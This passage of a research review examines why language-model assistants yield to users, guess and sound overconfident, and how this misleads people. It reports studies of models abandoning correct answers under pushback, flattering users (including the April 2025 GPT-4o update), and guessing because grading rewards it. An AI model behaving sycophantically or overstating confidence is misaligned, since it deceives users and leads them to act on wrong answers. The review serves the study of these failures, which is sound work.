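| User's second message | Wrong answers fixed, of 81 | Correct answers lost, of 119 | Accuracy afterward |
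|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong, without an alternative | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Assistants rarely corrected a wrong answer unless the user supplied the right one, but they abandoned nearly as many correct answers after a bare objection as after a wrong suggestion. Tran's conclusion that the named answer accounts for almost all of the effect therefore holds for corrections but not for abandoned correct answers.

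Asking the model to answer again corrected none of its 81 errors. Continuing to ask up to the fifth turn corrected two, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. Giving the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which favours keeping errors. Tran also had the model always pick the most likely next token, so a fresh chat was almost bound to produce the same answer. In a product that picks tokens partly at random, starting over might work a little better.

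Offering the model the option to abstain also repaired none of the errors, but abstention should be judged by how many errors it keeps from the user. The model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

Tran repeated the test on more questions and on three other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the message did not contain an answer, the repair rate in every case stayed below 15%, the limit Tran had set in advance.

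#### Repair by search

A search can supply the answer when the user can't. Tran gave four models one sentence from documents about each question. When given the sentence that the search program ranked highest, the models corrected only 22% to 27% of persistent errors, mainly because that sentence often did not contain the answer. They corrected 67% to 76% when Tran chose the best sentence that contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when Tran chose the best sentence that did not.

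Sentences without the answer also spoiled between 22% and 70% of correct answers, depending on the model. Tran therefore suggests checking that a retrieved passage contains the answer before using it as a correction. But an assistant that doesn't know the answer can't check this directly. When Tran checked passages against the model's own answer instead, the passages repaired only 2% to 12% of errors.

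#### Room to reason

Tran's models had to answer briefly, and none of the messages asked them to work through the question. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee limited the models' replies to either 96 tokens, which usually cut off their reasoning, or 1,024.

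| Model | Reply limit | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With four options, replacing each wrong answer with a random other option would fix a third of them. The longer replies fixed 43%, so the models must have done more than guess again. Objecting to every answer, right or wrong, helps only when a model's initial accuracy is below a certain threshold. For Qwen3-4B, that threshold rose from about 59% to 76%. Its actual accuracy was 66%, so the same objection went from slightly harmful to helpful.

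Lee's result limits what we can conclude from Tran's. A model may be able to correct itself without being told the answer if it can reason about the question and has options to compare. It is less clear that reasoning would help it recall an obscure name for an open-ended question. Both researchers used small open models and short answers, so we can't use either result to estimate how often current commercial assistants would correct their wrong answers.

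### What changes inside a model that agrees

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the model predicts the next token from its internal state at the last position. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for where in these layers a user's opinion starts to affect that state. They chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated a wrong opinion. They then copied the model's internal state at the last position from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. If this restores the correct answer, the opinion had already affected the state at that layer.

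In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12, but the model did not start to retrieve an answer until layer 17. The user's opinion therefore takes effect before retrieval and biases it. At least when the opinion comes with the question, the model does not seem to retrieve the right answer and then replace it with the user's.

A small set of attention heads produced most of this effect. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from the neutral run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user gave a wrong answer in a later turn, and also when the user described it without using any of its words. The heads therefore track which answer the user means and don't just copy the wording. Most were already active before post-training, but the strongest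 had more than twice as much influence afterward.

For bare objections, only four of the ten heads were the same, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. This could explain why bare objections in Tran's test removed so many correct answers but fixed few wrong ones, since they push the model away from its answer without directing it to another. Chen and colleagues studied models with at most 9 billion parameters, and one of the models gave way to bare objections too rarely to include in this part of the analysis.

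Switching off the attention heads that carry the user's opinion mostly preserved accuracy on neutral questions, which makes it a promising way to reduce sycophancy. But Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. If the heads carry whatever the user suggests, switching them off could also make a model ignore true corrections.

Shapira and colleagues found this kind of side effect with a related method. In two small open models, they set 1,000 of several billion weights to zero, choosing them only for their contribution to sycophantic answers. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from credible sources. Lee tried to make Qwen3-4B keep its answers by adding a fixed pattern to its internal state. With very short replies, this cut regressive flips from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut progressive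 flips from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

A user's claim can also influence the reasoning a model writes. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about images. For mathematics problems on which a model had adopted the user's wrong answer, they restored the reasoning it had written without the user's claim and let it answer again, and it was correct 79.2% of the time. This suggests that the claim had altered the reasoning as well as the final answer, although correct reasoning may also reveal the answer, as a user's correction does.

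### Whether confidence can guide the decision

To apply Bayes' rule, an assistant needs a good estimate of how likely its first answer is to be right. Tran compared four possible sources for that estimate in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The first was verbalized confidence, which is the confidence the model stated. The second was likelihood, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. The third was a probe, a simple statistical model that Tran had trained on the first answers to predict correctness from the model's internal state. The fourth was P(True), the probability that the model would reply "true" when asked whether its proposed answer was true.

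The table shows the average change in each measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the user's second message. Accuracy was 59.5% before that message.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterward | Verbalized confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is wrong and names a wrong one | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
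| Says the answer is wrong and names the correct one | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Verbalized confidence fell even when accuracy rose by 25 points. Likelihood rose in all three cases. The probe's score rose even on answers that stayed wrong, so on this model it partly reflected whether the model was keeping its answer. P(True) was the clearest warning sign, falling by about 0.85 on answers that a wrong suggestion had changed from correct to wrong.

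A useful measure should also rank correct answers above wrong ones. Before the second message, verbalized confidence did this for 56% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, barely better than chance, while the other three measures each did so for about 85%. After a wrong suggestion, P(True) stayed at 86%, but likelihood fell to 63% and the probe to 65%. An estimate from before the objection is therefore safer, unless the assistant can check P(True) again. The measures also disagreed on four other models, but in different ways, so the best measure for one model may not suit another.

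The confidence number an assistant states may not be an estimate of whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), as described in *Not One Belief*, found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later give its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities did track correctness.

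Even a fairly good internal estimate of correctness may not be enough to decide when to change an answer. With full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given at least 90% probability. Lee then tried to protect only the answers that were probably right. When a predictor classified the first answer as correct, Lee applied the pattern that makes the model keep its answer. The predictor ranked correct answers above wrong ones 81% of the time, but using it raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

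## Why training produces guessing, agreement and a confident tone

Models often have some usable information about whether an answer is right, yet they guess, give way to users and sound sure. One likely reason is that developers' training methods reward these habits. Researchers sometimes test this by changing the training and measuring how the answers change. More often, they examine what human raters or automatic scorers favour and infer what a model trained on those scores would learn, which is weaker evidence.

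### Guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model work out another one. To show that errors follow from this, Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier. It has to sort a mixture of statements, half valid and half random errors, and it counts a statement as valid if it assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that:

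Share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of possible valid statements, and E is the number of possible erroneous ones. V/E is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. A model that can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore produce many wrong ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes. For facts without a pattern, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

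This result applies to models that imitate text well, so it doesn't prove that a finished assistant must hallucinate. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on facts it never learned properly.

#### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training falls short of this because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so a developer who optimises for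 these scores will end up with a model that guesses. The grading also favours specific answers, since "September 30" might earn the point but "sometime in autumn" won't.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

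The expected score is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. Applying other penalties to its November 2026 results shows how much the penalty affects the scores, which are approximate and given per 100 questions.

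| Points lost per wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 44 |

Fable 5.1 leads Carbon by nine points when errors carry no penalty and trails by 42 when each error loses three points. Fable might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated the larger penalty, so the last row doesn't predict its score under those instructions. But a developer who looked only at the first row would have no reason to prefer Carbon.

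#### Objections to the grading argument

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two possible explanations besides grading. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can match the truth on every possible input, which would mean that developers can manage hallucination but never eliminate it. This conflicts less with Kalai and colleagues than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". A model can still avoid false statements by abstaining, even if it can't match the truth everywhere. The second explanation is that human raters reward agreement. If so, a penalty in benchmarks would not remove that source of false answers.

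A penalty also works only if the model can estimate p. The same work cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But Tran's test of Qwen2.5-7B showed that the confidence a model states in words can be much less informative, so a developer would have to train the model to act on its internal estimate instead.

Kalai and colleagues also claim that only a change in the scoring of mainstream benchmarks can solve the problem. That looks too strong now that Google's Gemini 4 models have such low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. But AA-Omniscience penalises errors, so the low rates would support the argument about incentives if Google trained or selected its models with such tests in mind. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it did. A direct test would be to train copies of one model under different penalties for errors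 and compare how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues instead infer the effect from the scoring rules.

### Agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer replies that agree with them, and developers then train models on those preferences. This explanation comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the crowd-workers' choices.

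Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters would choose, though not always the top one. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a reply by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. The link between agreement and preference is a correlation in existing data, and users are often right, so some of the preference for agreement may be a preference for correct answers.

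Developers use choices like these to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores replies during reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the error, it usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time. The 95% partly reflects persuasive writing. The researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts by its score on a similar preference model, while people had written the bare corrections without any such selection.

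Crowd-workers also usually chose the correction with an explanation over the sycophantic reply, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how hard it is to recognise a well-written falsehood, but they are weak evidence of how people react when a reply contradicts their own belief.

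#### Mixed results from optimisation

Sharma and colleagues also used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, and the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's stated answer or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. Some sycophancy was already present when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

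The researchers also made a second version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful replies to the conversation it was scoring. Replies picked with this version were less sycophantic than those picked with the original. This is experimental evidence that the scorer affects sycophancy, but it doesn't show that the original scorer made the model more sycophantic than it would have been with no scorer.

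Sharma and colleagues found that preference data favour both agreement and truth, and that raters usually chose the truth when a correction came with an explanation. Later work sometimes cites these findings for a stronger claim. For example, *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites them, along with one newer paper, as support for the statement that preference data "systematically favour agreeable responses over accurate ones".

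#### A check on three datasets

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) repeated the analysis on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, and separated justified from unjustified agreement. They had a language model judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a separate check, this kind of grading matched human judgements on about 92% of examples. They then took the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people chose the less agreeable one. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

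| Dataset | Who chose | Both replies equally agreeable | Margin for all claims | Margin for valid factual claims | Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

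People somewhat preferred replies that agreed with the user, but often in cases where the user was right. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because users there favoured agreement most strongly when a claim about morals or relationships was invalid. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred replies that resisted such claims. So the preference depends on who is choosing and what the developer asks them to do, and developers can change both.

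If most users in a dataset are right, a model trained on it may learn that agreeing earns a reward without learning to check the claim first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on any of the datasets, so it remains an inference.

Reward models appear to learn something like this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available models on questions where each had scored the correct answer highest. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They tried to remove this bias by deleting part of the models' internal signal, but could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. Mohsin and colleagues blame the single score, which can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from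 one that ignores evidence, and propose separate rewards for resisting pressure and responding to evidence.

#### Changing the reward directly

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one intervention, using an AI judge in place of human preferences. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. Although the request did not mention sycophancy, the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

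The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with reinforcement learning. The judge emphasised one of the values for some copies and its opposite for others. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained on its opposite. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, and the gap grew during training. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 percentage points.

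This experiment shows that a reward can increase unjustified agreement even when nobody intends it to. But the effect was small. A copy trained with a neutral judge scored 37.9%, so emphasising a value added only about two points, and the researchers had looked for values that would have an effect. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences were positive for some and negative for others.

Post-training as a whole doesn't necessarily make models more agreeable, and in PARROT it made two small models less so. Most of the attention heads that Chen and colleagues linked to agreement were also active before post-training. Models therefore seem to learn much of this tendency from pretraining on human text, and the rewards developers choose then strengthen or weaken it.

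### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of rewards going wrong in a public product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update had combined several training changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal,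 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their instructions did not specifically mention sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

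The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured ratings, preferences between replies and usage, which reflect much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. If users like a reply because it agrees with them, sycophancy will improve the test results. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

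OpenAI restored more balanced replies by rolling the update back, which is strong evidence that something in the update caused the change. But the company removed all the changes at once, so the rollback doesn't show what effect the thumbs-up data had. OpenAI writes only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account gives a rate of sycophantic replies or reports whether factual errors increased. They mostly describe the model flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

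OpenAI also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in an experiment with 14 models, using invented users and messages written to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Information about the user can therefore make an assistant more agreeable without further training.

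### A confident tone

Grading for correctness explains why models guess, but not why their guesses sound sure. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a reward based only on correctness does not depend on how much confidence a model expresses. "September 30, but I'm guessing" gets the same reward as "definitely September 30". Models probably learn to sound sure from scorers that also judge the wording.

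*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored different ways of expressing confidence. Plain statements, which give no sign of how sure the model is, scored 4.03 on average, compared with 0.82 for statements with added words of certainty and −1.86 for statements with words of doubt. The highest-scoring style is also how assistants usually sound. Human raters' choices showed a similar bias against doubt but no preference for emphatic certainty.

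Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the versions without that training did the opposite. This suggests that the feedback stage changes their tone, though comparing finished models can't show which part of that stage is responsible.

Reward models can also give a reply a higher reward just because it states more confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that attached high or low confidence scores to identical replies. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence versions, even for replies that had lost the original comparison.

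The bias persists in newer reward models. According to Fein and colleagues, a good reward model should score direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and compared the scores. All five reward models instead favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

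They also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers, to test whether each reward model favoured labels that matched its own ability to answer the question. The correlation was at most 0.35, and almost zero for the oldest of the five reward models. Training with these reward models therefore gives a language model little incentive to reserve a confident tone for answers that are likely to be right.

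An assistant trained with one of these reward models could raise its score by dropping the hedge from a wrong answer. This is a plausible cause of overconfidence, but Fein and colleagues tested the reward models without training assistants with them. They also used relatively small public models, and the large AI companies may use reward models with different biases.

### Training models to sound warm

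In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tested how a warmer tone affects a model's accuracy. They rewrote the assistant's replies in real conversations with more empathy, informal language and validation, while aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on these replies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, and compared each with its original version. The training set contained 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

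They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human judgements. The warm models had higher error rates on every test, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The gap widened when the user expressed sadness or stated a false belief.

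| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The paper's summary reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

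The researchers changed the training themselves, so this is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of existing assistants. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama model on the knowledge test, so most had not simply lost ability. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for less than half a point of the increase in errors. Training on rewritten conversations is not harmful in itself, since training three of the models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral versions of the same replies had effects ranging from a 13-point decrease in error rates to a 3-point increase.

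Telling models to be warm in the system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 12 points in Llama-70B and 14 points in Qwen-32B. A company could therefore make an assistant somewhat less accurate just by changing the instructions that set its tone.

The study tested warmth, which is different from confidence, and did not measure how sure the replies sounded. The warm and cold replies may also have differed in other ways, since a rewrite that adds validation can easily soften a correction. The results for the cold models are still relevant because direct, neutral replies are close to the flat tone that reward models score highly. Training on that style did not generally make the answers less accurate, so its main risk is probably that it makes wrong answers harder to recognise.

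## How a confident answer affects the people who rely on it

Chat assistants state right and wrong answers in much the same matter-of-fact tone, and their training does little to discourage this. A reader who can recognise a wrong answer loses only a little time, but one who can't may act on it.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well models and their readers can tell the models' right answers from the wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They could not see the model's own probabilities. The table shows how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

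| Model and questions | Model's own probabilities | People reading the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

The readers did little better than chance at judging which answers to doubt, although the models' probabilities contained useful information about this. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions probably increased this overestimate. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and a reader who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

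In a second experiment, the models' explanations began with words such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the researchers also varied their length. Readers' confidence closely followed how certain the wording sounded. It was also higher for long explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words than for bare statements of about 9 words. But readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation (54% of pairs) than after a bare statement (57%). Most of these readers lacked the knowledge to check the extra detail in a long explanation.

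The readers also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were about as accurate as the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the opening words to the model's own confidence improved readers' estimates but not their answers. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell readers which answer is right. Similarly, the bare objections in Tran's test made models abandon answers without finding the right ones.

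*Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between 52% and 68% may be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large for that.

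### Answers that begin with doubt

If readers respond to doubt, an assistant could protect them from its mistakes by expressing it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, which they could answer using any resource. One group had no assistant. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given in July 2023, half of them wrong. The first of these three groups saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For the second, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For the third, half began with an impersonal phrase, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

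| What people saw | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

Answers that expressed no doubt helped users somewhat when correct and did much more harm when wrong. Expressing doubt in the first person removed nearly half of that harm without lowering users' accuracy on the questions the assistant got right. The overall gain from expressing doubt impersonally was not statistically significant.

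The group without an assistant did best, but the assistant was wrong half the time, which is far worse than most products. These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an assistant has to be before it helps. Let p be the share of its answers that are right. Compared with having no assistant, plain answers add 10.6 points of accuracy on the questions the assistant gets right and cost 31.7 points on the ones it gets wrong. The two balance when:

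10.6p = 31.7(1 − p), so p = 31.7 / 42.3 ≈ 75%

The same calculation gives about 58% for answers that express first-person doubt. It assumes that people would treat each answer the same way regardless of the assistant's overall record. Members of the comparison group also did more work for their score, basing 93% of their answers on their own web searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain answers.

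The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt didn't show readers which answers were wrong. It helped by making people more cautious in general. When wrong answers expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group still avoided 43.6% of the errors, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw only plain answers. This extra caution accounted for most of the advantage of first-person doubt. The group that saw impersonal wording avoided 32.8%, so impersonal doubt helped only where it appeared.

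Expressions of doubt also made people want to use the system less. The first-person group rated their desire to use it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. A company that judges its assistant by how many users come back would have a reason to remove them, even though they made people's answers more accurate.

The same data show roughly how well people choose which answers to reject. With plain answers, they rejected 33.0% of the wrong ones and 11.5% of the right ones, a ratio of about three. In the earlier pushback example, that ratio was barely enough to keep an assistant with 80% accuracy from becoming less accurate. When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, the ratio rose to nearly five. But people don't voice every disagreement, so rejecting an answer is only a rough proxy for objecting to it.

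#### Showing uncertainty as a score

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted this design for 192 people and answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were again wrong. They displayed the model's own estimates of its uncertainty instead of adding words of doubt. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and another saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

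None of these displays made people more accurate. The three groups answered 62% to 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for a group that saw no uncertainty. Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the assistant from 67% to 73%. Scores for the reasoning steps made people check less. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% without scores, and ran fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But models often give high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately kept that flaw in the display, so the scores were not a reliable substitute for checking.

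The experiment does not replicate *I’m Not Sure, But…*, because its participants never saw an assistant say in ordinary words that it was unsure. With 48 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest benefit. It does show that displaying uncertainty can backfire, and that the effect depends on whether the display leads people to check the answer.

The participants were overconfident in their answers. When the assistant was wrong, people in the group that saw no uncertainty were right only about half the time, yet they rated their confidence in their own final answers to those questions at 4.1 out of 5. In every group, people were more confident in their own answers than in the assistant's, even though the two usually matched, so they seem to have trusted an answer more once they had adopted it.

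### When good answers don't get through

Besides accepting bad answers, people also fail to use good ones. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student's sudden and very severe headache, and acted as though it had happened to them at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

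The researchers also gave each model the full scenario without a participant in between.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

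Using these models gave participants no measurable advantage over what they would have done anyway. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. The share fell by at least another 34 percentage points in participants' final answers, so more than half of the total drop came after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition.

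Performance dropped in conversation partly because participants left out necessary information. When the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, they found that 16 opening messages were incomplete, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those cases. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

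The later loss looks much like the result from Steyvers and colleagues. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so their selections were hardly more accurate than the suggestions they chose from. Naming the right condition among several wrong ones helps little if the reader can't tell which is right. The trial did not vary how sure the assistants sounded, so it can't show whether clearer signs of confidence would have helped people choose.

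The scenarios were also invented. Someone who is really ill knows their own symptoms without reading them and has more reason to keep asking, but may also be frightened or in pain. The three models are now old, and a newer assistant might ask better questions before suggesting anything.

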